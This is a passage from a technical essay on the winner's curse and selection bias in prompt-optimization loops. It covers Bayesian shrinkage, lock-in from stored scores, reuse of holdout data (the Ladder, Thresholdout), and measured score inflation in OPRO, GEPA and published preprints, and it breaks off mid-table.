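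Suppose we score half of the 1,000 prompts on 200 items and the other half on only 50. Scores from 50 items have twice the noise, so they spread much further in both directions, and the overall winner almost always comes from that half. Its real lead averages 1.8 points. Discarding all 500 prompts tested on 50 items and taking the top scorer from the rest would raise that average to 3.2 points.

The same thing can happen with two candidates. Prompt A gets 150 of 200 questions right (75%), and Prompt B gets 20 of 25 right (80%). Both come from the pool with an average of 70% and s = 2.

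| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 25 |
| Selection score (%) | 75 | 80 |
| Noise σ (points) | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Reliability | 0.28 | 0.045 |
| Expected true quality (%) | 71.4 | 70.5 |

B has the higher score, but A is the better choice because it has about a 64% chance of being truly better. B's score on 25 questions is such weak evidence of its quality that B would need to answer all of them correctly to match A's estimated quality.

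### Smith and Winkler's remedy

The calculation for the two prompts is a simple case of the Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler propose for the optimizer's curse. The remedy starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone sees the scores. Bayes' rule combines the prior with each score, giving more weight to more accurate scores, and produces a posterior, the updated distribution. The decision maker then ranks the options by their posterior averages instead of their raw scores. Statisticians call these averages shrinkage estimates because they pull each score towards the prior average.

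*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, gives short proofs that picking the option with the highest posterior average has two useful properties. First, the average disappointment is zero, because an option's posterior average is by definition its expected true value given all the scores, whichever option the scores lead one to pick. Second, the choice is at least as good on average as picking the top raw score, because it has the highest expected value given those scores. Raw scores lack the first property because they are unbiased only for fixed true values, and a decision maker knows the scores but not the true values.

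Both proofs assume that the prior is correct. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get it, and describes an alternative that needs no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable quality, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard deviations of its own noise while its true quality still met that minimum. With a minimum of 71% accuracy, the method selects A, whose estimate is 1.2 standard deviations above the minimum, compared with 1.0 for B. With a minimum of 74%, it selects B, which is 0.7 above, compared with 0.3 for A. However, the method doesn't estimate how good the chosen prompt is, and its choice depends on a minimum that somebody has to pick.

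### Getting the prior from the scores

Someone running a search can estimate the prior from the N scores, whereas a business executive choosing between three investments may have little basis for one. The average score gives the centre of the prior. The searcher usually also has a good estimate of σ, and subtracting σ² from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of s². This method is called empirical Bayes.

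The comments on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* include an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes hold 45 coins, including the one marked 60, which looks best.

The labels alone give reason to doubt the winner's lead. The nine noisy labels have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so only about 7% of the variation seems to be real. Shrinking the label of 60 towards the nine labels' average of 48.6 gives an estimate of 49.4 coins, slightly less than the 50 in the first box. This estimate is still too high, and with only nine labels it could easily have been above 50.

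Small prompt pools have the same weakness. With ten prompts from the 200-item example, the variance of the scores falls below the noise variance about 30% of the time, which wrongly makes it look as if the prompts don't differ. With 1,000 prompts, the estimated reliability will usually lie between 0.24 and 0.31, close to the true 0.28.

So far the prior has been a normal curve. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studied a method that works without assuming any particular shape for the true values. If f(x) is the density of scores across the pool, meaning how common scores near x are, then Tweedie's formula gives

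expected true quality at score x = x + σ² · (slope of log f at x).

Above the most common score, the density falls as x rises, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. The faster high scores become rare, the larger the reduction. For a normal pool, the slope is −(x − average)/(s² + σ²), and the formula again multiplies the lead by the reliability.

The calculation no longer requires the prior, but the noise must be normal with a known σ (a more general version covers some other kinds of noise). In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines describes sorting the scores into bins, counting them, fitting a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts and reading off its slope. Geneticists use the formula on scans that test very large numbers of DNA variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts it with an older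 method that corrects each variant's estimate without considering the others.

The formula is hard to apply to a search loop because it uses the slope of the density at the winner's score, which is at the very edge of the pool. There is only one score there, so the answer depends heavily on how the fitted curve behaves at its end.

### Does a Bayesian need to correct for selection?

The shrinkage calculation doesn't depend on the number of candidates, N, or on the candidate's rank. In the example, a prompt that scores 82.3% has an expected true accuracy of 73.4% whether it was the best of 1,000 or the only one tried. Classical statistics, by contrast, requires a correction for picking the highest score.

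The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this disagreement in 1994. On the Bayesian view, the posterior already takes all the data into account, so it doesn't matter whether someone chose the quantity of interest before or after seeing the results. Dawid accepted the logic but was uneasy about it, and argued that the convenient priors used for such problems build in more certainty than is reasonable.

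Senn (2008) checked the claim by simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. Each run had ten drugs whose true effects had a variance of 1, measured with a noise variance of 4, so the reliability was 0.2. Senn recorded a randomly chosen drug in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement in another 500. The slope of true effect against measured effect was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. Although the winners had higher measurements, a given measurement predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

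Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that someone who states a normal prior with a known average and spread claims to know as much as if they had seen the exact true effects of thousands of drugs. Noisy measurements of nine other drugs therefore add nothing.

People rarely know that much, and accounting for the uncertainty changes the estimate. In his 2008 article, Senn also considered drugs that belong to a chemical family whose average effect is uncertain. The other drugs' results then help estimate the family's average, and so the winner's effect. In one example, the winner measures 3, the others average 1, and the simple prior gives an estimate of 2 for the winner. If the drugs in the family are identical, the estimate falls to about 1.6 with two drugs and 1.0 with a hundred. But if most of the variation lies within the family, the estimate can be slightly higher than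 2. Rewrites of one prompt form a family in this sense, so how far to shrink a winning rewrite's score depends partly on the other rewrites' scores.

A Bayesian does have to allow for selection among repeated runs of a single candidate, because all the runs measure the same thing. Senn imagines splitting 200 measurements of one drug into ten groups of 20 and reporting the group with the highest average. Running one prompt with ten random seeds and reporting the best run is the same mistake, and the right estimate uses all ten runs.

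García Rasines describes a related distinction by the statistician Daniel Yekutieli. If each attempt draws a new candidate with its own true quality, the ordinary posterior is correct even for candidates selected for their high scores. If one instead measures the same candidate repeatedly until it scores high, the posterior needs a correction. Searching over different prompts is the first case, and rerunning an evaluation until a prompt passes is the second.

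For a search over different prompts, the Bayesian argument holds only if the prior is right. Dawid himself warns, in a comment accompanying Senn's 2013 post, that selection can enormously increase how much the answer depends on the prior.

### What a wrong prior does

The simplest error is a wrong value for s. Suppose the true value is 2 points, as before, but the operator believes it is 4. The assumed reliability is 0.60 instead of 0.28. This makes no difference for a prompt with an average score, and it adds about 1.3 points to the estimate for a prompt that scores one standard deviation above average. It adds 4 points for the best of 1,000 prompts, so the corrected score still contains almost half of the original inflation. If the operator instead believes s is 1 point, the corrected score for the best prompt is 2.3 points too low.

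A very wide prior, even when chosen out of caution, has the same effect as the first error taken to its limit. It treats nearly all of the variation in scores as real and leaves the scores almost unchanged. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee of zero disappointment then fails unless the true values are that spread out. Smith and Winkler's partial answer is a hierarchical prior, which also treats the average true value as uncertain and shrinks scores towards a mixture of the prior average and the average of the scores. This requires choosing a distribution over the prior as well, and Hayashi (2025) warns that results depend significantly on both.

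The shape of the prior can matter as much as its width. In one of Efron's examples, 5,000 true values come from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so most are small and a few are large. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about three of the 5,000 scores will exceed 8. The correct estimate for a score of 8 is 7, because with this prior high scores are too high by about 1 on average, however high they are. A normal prior with the same average and spread would halve the score's distance from the average and give 4.5, which underestimates a large real effect.

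Prompt pools could be skewed in either direction. The next table compares three pools of 1,000 prompts on the 200-item test, all with the same average quality and s = 2. In the last two, a tenth of the prompts differ from the rest by 6.7 points.

| Pool | Measured lead | Real lead | Real lead estimated with a normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| A tenth much worse | 11.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
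| A tenth much better | 14.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

The reliability is 0.28 in all three pools, yet the real lead ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 points. One would expect a pool like the second when most prompts are already about as good as the model allows and a few are broken. Once the search has avoided the broken ones, widening it adds inflation but no quality, so the two no longer grow in a fixed proportion. In the third pool, good ideas are rare, and the normal prior underestimates the real lead when the search finds one.

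An operator with 1,000 scores could tell these pools apart, because the skew in the scores would be about five times its sampling error. With 50 scores, the skew would be roughly the same size as its sampling error, and the three pools would look much alike.

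## What happens when the same test items are reused

So far all the candidates have competed in a single contest, but a search loop usually runs for many rounds. In each round it compares new candidates with the incumbent, the one it currently keeps. It accepts a change only if the change scores better, and luck from one round can carry over into the next through a stored score or reused test items.

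### What acceptance does to a measured gain

A loop might propose one change per round and accept it if its measured gain over the incumbent is positive. As in a single contest, positive noise helps a change pass, so the noise in accepted changes is positive on average. Hu and Tang work out the case of a change that truly lowers the score by one standard deviation of the noise. It passes only if the noise exceeds one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The noise in those cases averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the loop records an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations when the true effect is a loss of 1.

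The same calculation works for other true effects, again in standard deviations of the noise.

| True effect | Chance of acceptance | Average noise if accepted | Average logged gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| −2 | 2% | 2.37 | 0.37 |

Harmful changes seldom pass, but the ones that do are the most overrated, and in the log they look like small improvements.

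The damage depends on how good the proposals are. Suppose four in five proposals lower the true score by one standard deviation and the rest raise it by one. Then 43% of accepted changes are harmful, and the average accepted change has a logged gain of 0.96 standard deviations but a real gain of only 0.14. Such a mix is plausible, since most rewrites after the first were harmful in Hu and Tang's experiments.

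If every proposal is harmful, a loop that draws fresh test items each round makes the prompt or program steadily worse while recording only gains. Trying more candidates per round speeds up the decline. If each round has one candidate, and it is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, the loop accepts it 16% of the time. With four such candidates and independent noise, the loop accepts one in 50% of rounds.

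### Storing the incumbent's score or measuring it again

The search's behavior after an acceptance depends on how the loop treats the new incumbent's score. In one design, the loop scores each child once and compares that score with the one its parent received when the parent was accepted. If the child is accepted, its score becomes the new bar. The bar never falls, and it includes whatever luck was in the score that set it. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) attributes this design to program databases like FunSearch's.

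In the other design, the loop draws a fresh batch of items, runs both parent and child on it, keeps the better one and discards both scores. The parent's earlier luck therefore doesn't affect the comparison. Each step takes twice as many evaluations, but differences in item difficulty cancel out because both candidates are tested on the same items.

GEPA, an optimizer that revises prompts after reading transcripts, compares each new program with its parent on a fresh minibatch of training items. If the new program passes, GEPA also scores it on a validation set. That score stays fixed and helps decide which program GEPA returns.

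Measuring the parent again removes the luck from its score only if the test items are new, because repeated runs on the same items leave the noise from the choice of items in place.

Li's preprint, dated November 2026, compares the designs in a simulation where each child inherits part of its parent's quality. Scores are in units of the standard deviation of quality among fresh candidates. In one setting, the noise has the same standard deviation, and the stored score exceeds true quality by 1.98, 2.89 and 3.62 noise standard deviations after 32, 512 and 8,192 evaluations. In another, the noise is a third as large, so the published excesses of 0.47, 0.74 and 0.96 have to be tripled to convert them to the same units. The table lists both beside the average inflation that the normal model gives for a single contest among equally many fresh candidates.

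| Evaluations | Loop, noise equal to quality spread | Single contest, same noise | Loop, noise a third of quality spread | Single contest, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 2.89 | 2.15 | 2.22 | 0.96 |
| 8,192 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.88 | 1.20 |

The loop's score is more inflated than the single contest's in every row. This is probably because children resemble their parent, so the loop keeps choosing among nearly equal candidates, where luck has the most influence on which one is chosen.

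The stored-score loop nevertheless found the best candidates in the long run. With noise equal to the quality spread, it reached a true quality of 3.52 after 8,192 evaluations, compared with 2.69 for the single contest and 1.14 for the loop that measured again. The loop that measured again had levelled off by 512 evaluations because it kept accepting harmful changes that cancelled the improvements. With only 32 evaluations, the single contest found much better candidates than either loop.

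### A run with a language model

Li also ran both designs using a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to rewrite a rule for packing items into bins. A rule's score on one packing problem is a lower bound on the number of bins needed, divided by the number the rule used. The starting rule averaged 0.943. Each design had six runs at each of four batch sizes, and the table gives the average number of acceptances per run in the second half of the search.

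| Problems per score | Excess of the stored score | Late acceptances, stored score | Late acceptances, measured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0151 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.0099 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| 16 | 0.0033 | 1.5 | 13.0 |
| 64 | 0.0015 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

When each score was based on one problem, the real improvement over the starting rule was about 0.007, and roughly two thirds of the apparent progress was luck. With 64 problems per score, luck accounted for about an eighth of the apparent progress.

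Storing scores had an advantage in simulation, but in the real runs the stored-score loop was never ahead in true quality at equal numbers of evaluations, although the differences were within or close to the error margins. Li suggests that measuring parent and child on the same problems made up for the extra evaluations, since it roughly halved the noise in each comparison. In simulations with a similar handicap, storing scores usually pulled ahead only after about 500 evaluations, and the real runs stopped at 400 or fewer. This comparison was exploratory and covered one task and one model.

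Li also registered predictions before the searches began, but these tested a different claim. The theory treats noise as a temperature, so a search with noisier comparisons moves to worse candidates more often. It uses the noise and the quality of unselected rewrites to predict the level that a loop should reach if it measures again. On bin packing, the prediction was too high in all 16 cases where the model edited the parent rule and too low in seven of the eight where it wrote a new one. In a later test on prompts, the searches exceeded the predictions, and a correction fitted on bin packing failed in one of two settings. Larger batches improved results in six of seven settings, but almost any theory would predict that. The failed predictions do not affect the measured excess of the stored scores.

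### Lock-in

Late acceptances nearly stop because a lucky incumbent's score is often too high for real improvements to beat. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. If luck adds 7 points to the incumbent's score, every child looks 7 points worse by comparison, unless the child shares some of that luck.

Prompt B in the opening example has a true accuracy of 63% but won with a score of 70%. Suppose one later child has a true accuracy of 66% and another has 60%. The next table gives each child's chance of replacing B under three designs, all with 100 questions per score. In the last two designs, the noise in the parent's score and the noise in the child's score have a correlation of 0.8.

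| Design | Better child (66%) passes | Worse child (60%) passes |
|---|---|---|
| B's stored score, child on other questions | 20% | 2% |
| B's stored score, child on the same questions | 70% | 7% |
| Both measured on the same fresh questions | 84% | 16% |

Lock-in is strongest in the first row, where four out of five real improvements of 3 points are rejected. But the high stored score also keeps out nearly all the harmful changes, so storing scores can work well in a long search. Measuring both prompts again lets most improvements through, but it also lets through eight times as many harmful changes as storing scores does.

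In the second row, the child inherits much of B's luck because it tends to get the same questions right. This makes it easier for the child to pass, but its logged score still includes the luck. Lock-in should therefore be weaker for small edits scored on a fixed set than when the ideas or questions are new. Hu and Tang's data are consistent with lock-in but do not isolate it as the cause.

### What adaptive reuse can do in the worst case

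Reusing a fixed selection set creates another problem when earlier scores influence later candidates. If all k candidates are instead written before any are scored, the chance that at least one score on m items is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²m), so the largest error is of order √(log k / m). Squaring the number of candidates raises this error by only about 40%.

The argument holds only if the candidates do not depend on the selection set. In a search loop they do, because each score contains information about the items, and the proposer or the selection rule uses it to produce the next candidate. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end, because reuse invalidates the usual guarantees.

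Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how bad reuse can get. Imagine a contest with m hidden yes-or-no answers, where each entry is a full list of guesses and the organiser reports its score. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

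Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√m on average, or 0.6 percentage points with 4,000 questions. The vote combines these small advantages while the lists' random errors mostly cancel out, so the final entry beats 50% by an amount of order √(k/m), even though the attacker knows nothing about the questions.

The normal approximation gives the following scores for 4,000 questions.

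| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

The true accuracy of every entry is 50%. The middle column shows the ordinary winner's curse, which barely grows, and the last column shows what an attacker can add by combining scores. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final entry's public score rose well above 50%, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 was still at chance. Rounding the published scores helps only if it is coarser than about 1/√m, or 1.6 points here.

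A prompt optimizer exploits reused test items much less effectively than a deliberate attacker, because it cannot set the answer to each question separately and usually searches for instructions that work in general. But methods that combine parts of several high-scoring prompts resemble the vote, since each part may have scored well by luck on different questions.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

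Both defences against adaptive reuse limit how much the scores reveal. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a scoring rule for contests, publishes a new, rounded score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the contestant learns only that the entry didn't beat it by that margin.

The proof counts the different entries a contestant could produce. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.1 the published score can improve only about ten times. This limits how many different histories a contestant could see, and therefore how many different entries any fixed strategy could produce. The argument for candidates written in advance then applies to all of these possible entries. With a suitable margin, the published best score is, with high probability, within order (log(km)/m)^(1/3) of the best true score so far, whatever the contestant's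 strategy.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 entries, the theorem's constants allow an error of about 22 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error was far smaller, about what is expected from the best of k random lists. The simulation used a version of the Ladder that automatically sets its margin to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. Blum and Hardt call this significance test mainly heuristic. They also replayed 1,785 entries from a real photo-quality contest, and the ranking was almost the same as the official one.

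The Ladder does not remove the ordinary winner's curse. Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring rule can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k / m), even for entries written in advance. The Ladder's protection also weakens if one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A search that keeps several incumbents, each with its own stored score, may have the same weakness.

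The reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, handles more general questions. The analyst can study a training set freely but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the algorithm computes its average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training score.
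3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and subtracts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst whose candidates do equally well on both sets learns almost nothing about the holdout set. The added noise also limits how much any single holdout item can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of that size.

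This guarantee is also of little use for prompt search. With the published constants, answering 1,000 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence requires about 1.7 million holdout items, even with a budget of one overfitted candidate. Dwork and colleagues note that a tighter analysis is possible, but selection sets of a few hundred items are far smaller than this.

A simpler method from the same work, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a set number of yeses. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions about whether a candidate meets some threshold and stops after three yeses. Counting the possible sequences of answers gives a 95% guarantee that, with 4,000 items, every candidate's holdout score is within about 6 points of its true score. For 1,000 candidates written in advance, the same calculation gives 3.6 points. With 200 items, the figures are 27 and 16 points, so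 even with SparseValidate the guarantee needs thousands of items to be informative.

### Why contests show so little overfitting

Real contests have shown much less overfitting than the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a platform where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public part of the test set. Kaggle bases the final ranking on scores from a private part, which it keeps secret until the end. If teams had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would have been higher than their private ones.

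In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores nearly always matched closely. Among the top tenth of submissions, the differences were somewhat larger but typically below one percentage point. Many were still larger than chance alone would produce under an idealised model, so some overfitting may have occurred. The clear exceptions were a contest with only 90 public test items, one with recordings from just seven people, and one that had not split its data at random.

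*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports similar evidence from ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that had been heavily reused for years. It cites a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, which found that models ranked in much the same order on newly collected images as on the benchmark. This suggests that choosing models by their benchmark scores had led people to good models. The finding is weaker evidence about whether the scores were inflated, because they could all be too high by similar amounts.

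Automated searches have a more mixed record. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over the settings of learning algorithms, such as how strongly to penalise complicated models. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, which is harm from fitting the validation score too closely.

Large test sets are one explanation for the contest results. Among the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the smallest public test set had 3,171 items. For 24,263 independent and equally good submissions at 70% accuracy, the normal formula would predict 3.3 points of inflation on that set. Similar submissions and real differences in quality would lower that figure. For the contest with the most submissions and about 249,000 public items, the same formula gives only 0.4 points. Differences below one point are therefore compatible with the ordinary winner's curse. The Kaggle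 results are evidence against the adaptive worst case, but they do not show that a winner chosen on 100 items has an accurate score.

Other explanations concern what contestants submit and how they use the scores:

- Submissions make similar mistakes, which reduces the effective number of candidates, as Mania and colleagues found for ImageNet models.
- Contestants may pay attention to a score only when it clearly beats their previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that they would then be following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.
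- Tasks with many possible answers are harder to overfit by reusing the test set, a theoretical result that *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* credits to Feldman and colleagues (2019).
- Real progress may simply be easier than overfitting, as Roelofs and colleagues conclude for most of the contests they studied.

### Loops that show the proposer its mistakes

The explanation based on size doesn't apply to most prompt searches, because a selection set of 16 to 256 items is much smaller than a typical contest's test set. Similarity helps more, because rewrites of one prompt share many of their errors. But when luck inflates a prompt's score, similar rewrites share that inflation, so similarity reduces the inflation added in each round without removing what has already built up.

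Whether a loop behaves like the Ladder depends on what the proposer is given. If it is given only the incumbent, the loop is close to a Ladder with no margin, because scores influence the proposer only through which candidates win. OPRO reveals more because it gives the proposer a list of earlier instructions and their scores.

Showing the proposer its failed items reveals far more than showing it a score. A score on 200 questions has only 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. Four failed questions with their correct answers can contain hundreds of bits, and they identify which mistakes to fix. The proposer can respond with a general rule or with one that works only for those four questions. Kaggle contestants never see the correct answers in the public test set, so the contest results are weak evidence about this kind of feedback. Having many possible answers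 makes the correct one harder to guess, but this doesn't prevent overfitting when the loop supplies it.

If the failures come from the selection set, that set has become training data, and its scores can rise through memorisation as well as luck. If they come from a separate pool, the selection set affects the search only through its scores, and the reassuring explanations apply better, except for the one based on size. GEPA can work this way, taking its failures from training minibatches and choosing the final program on a validation set.

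Hu and Tang used both arrangements. They showed the proposer failures from the selection set in their exploratory runs, and failures from a separate pool of 256 items in their later pre-registered runs. They also changed the random seeds and the held-out questions, so comparing the two sets of runs cannot isolate the effect of showing the proposer its selection items. Scores were still inflated with the separate pool. In the pre-registered runs with 16 selection items, the final scores were well above held-out accuracy.

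## Measurements in prompt optimizers

OPRO, one of the first prompt optimizers, produced inflated scores. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which introduced it, reports that training accuracy was often 5 to 20% higher than test accuracy.

OPRO chose instructions on small samples. For each task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it searched with a fifth of the examples, at most 50. By default it tried eight instructions at each of 200 steps, or 1,600 in total. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 50 examples is 5.7 points. The best of 1,600 equally good instructions would therefore score about 8 points too high if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, and about 16 points too high if their errors were independent. Selection alone could explain gaps as large as those OPRO showed. The problem was milder on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the search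 used about 260 questions. The instruction "Let's do the math!" beat the starting instruction by 17.7 points on those questions and by 15.5 on the test set.

OPRO's developers knew about the gap but chose not to set aside a validation set. They argued that overfitting does little harm if all instructions overfit to a similar extent, because the best instruction on the training questions is then still the best on new ones. In two experiments, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but the reported score is still too high. The accuracy curves are also averages over three runs, so they cannot show how often the top-scoring instruction was not the best on new questions.

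The paper's test scores are also slightly inflated by selection, because its main GSM8K table lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. With 1,319 test questions, the top score among 100 equally good independent instructions would be less than 3 points too high, while OPRO's best instruction beat "Let's think step by step" by 8.4 points.

### Loops with 600 held-out questions

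The most detailed measurements come from an October 2026 preprint by Hu and Tang. They had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrite their own instructions for GSM8K and two classification tasks, TREC (50 types of question) and Banking77 (77 categories of customer message). Each starting instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

In each round, the model read its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new instructions. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which it reused in every round, and replaced the current instruction with the best new one if that scored higher. Hu and Tang also held out 600 questions for each task, which measure the difference between two instructions with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

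Some exploratory runs scored every rewrite, including those the loop rejected, on the held-out questions. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, at least on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the instructions changed these figures little.

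Hu and Tang then repeatedly split the held-out questions in two, picked each round's best rewrite on the smaller part and tested it on the larger. When they used 16 questions to pick the winner, it kept only 1 to 51% of its measured lead over the round's average. The normal selection model predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points. The error fell to 3 points when they replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of effects, which included a few very bad rewrites. These predictions used the spread of true effects from the same runs, so they test the model's form more than its ability to forecast.

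### The pre-registered runs

For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses in advance and ran each version of the loop eight times with different random seeds. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives the results, in points, for loops that keep any measured improvement.

| Model and task | Score minus held-out accuracy: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
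|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In three of the four settings, the results clearly supported the hypothesis that a larger selection set reduces this gap. In the fourth, Banking77, the gap shrank by 10.5 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

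Little of the gap here comes from the small selection set being unusually easy or hard. Some runs with a stricter acceptance rule used the same 16 items but never changed the starting instruction. Their average gap was 0.0 points on Banking77 and 1.7 on GSM8K.

With 16 items, the inflation grew from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20, after subtracting the starting instruction's own luck. With 256 items, it averaged only 1.7 points in rounds 11 to 20. Using sixteen times as many items cut the noise to a quarter but reduced the inflation to an eighth. The normal model predicts such a steep fall when candidates differ in quality.

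The second hypothesis was that real gains grow with the size of the selection set. On TREC, increasing the set from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. Real gains did not grow on GSM8K, but no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points there, so better selection could add little.

The counts of accepted changes suggest that the larger set helped on TREC mainly because the loop recognised more good changes, not because it let fewer bad ones through. With 256 items, the eight runs of the 1.5B model accepted 46 changes, compared with 22 with the smaller set, and the harmful share stayed near one in six. TREC also had unusual room for improvement, since the starting instruction scored only 10.5% with the smaller model and 37.2% with the larger. For the larger model, a handwritten list defining the 50 labels added 17 points,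 nearly as much as the best loops.

A third hypothesis failed. In the exploratory runs on Banking77, loops with 16 items ended 5.4 points below the starting instruction while their own scores rose, and Hu and Tang predicted the same result for the new runs. In those runs, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which is compatible with no change, while the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points. Scores on a small selection set may therefore rise steadily without any improvement in accuracy, but the evidence that such loops lower accuracy is weak.

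### Stricter rules for accepting changes

The last two hypotheses concerned rules that should protect a loop from lucky changes. Hu and Tang tested three:

- The McNemar test counts only the questions that one instruction gets right and the other gets wrong, and accepts a change if the difference is significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
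- The Bayes gate shrinks the measured gains using a prior from earlier runs on the same task, and accepts a change if its estimated true gain and its measured gain are both positive.

None of these rules reliably beat simply keeping any measured improvement. With 16 questions, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points lower on average (p = 0.06) and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower. The McNemar test lowered the score on TREC by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. On 16 questions, a rewrite passes this test only if it fixes at least five and breaks none, or fixes enough more to offset any it breaks. The 16 TREC runs that used this test accepted three changes in total.

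The rules did better on single decisions with fresh test items. In a replay of rewrites from the exploratory runs, the average decision with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points under the simple rule and raised it by 0.28 under the Bayes gate. The gate accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% under the simple rule. About 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, almost the same share as under the simple rule, so it avoided damage by accepting fewer changes and was no better at telling good changes from bad.

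When a run reuses the same items throughout, lock-in may already make the simple rule cautious. One small experiment is consistent with this. On TREC with 64 items, three loops that reused their items accepted 16 changes and gained 21.3 points, while three loops that drew a new selection set each round accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) separates two ways a selection step could help, by blocking harmful rewrites and by offering several chances to find a good one. Choosing among five rewrites per step on validation data gave significantly better results than accepting every rewrite. Checking a single rewrite per step gave no significant improvement (p = 0.44). In that experiment, selection seems to have helped mainly by providing more candidates.

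### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also measured two widely used optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions, with five random seeds for each condition. Both optimizers use the validation set as the selection set. The table compares the gain on that set with the gain on the 600 held-out questions. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 1,000 metric calls, where each call runs one candidate on one item.

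| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Gain on validation set | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
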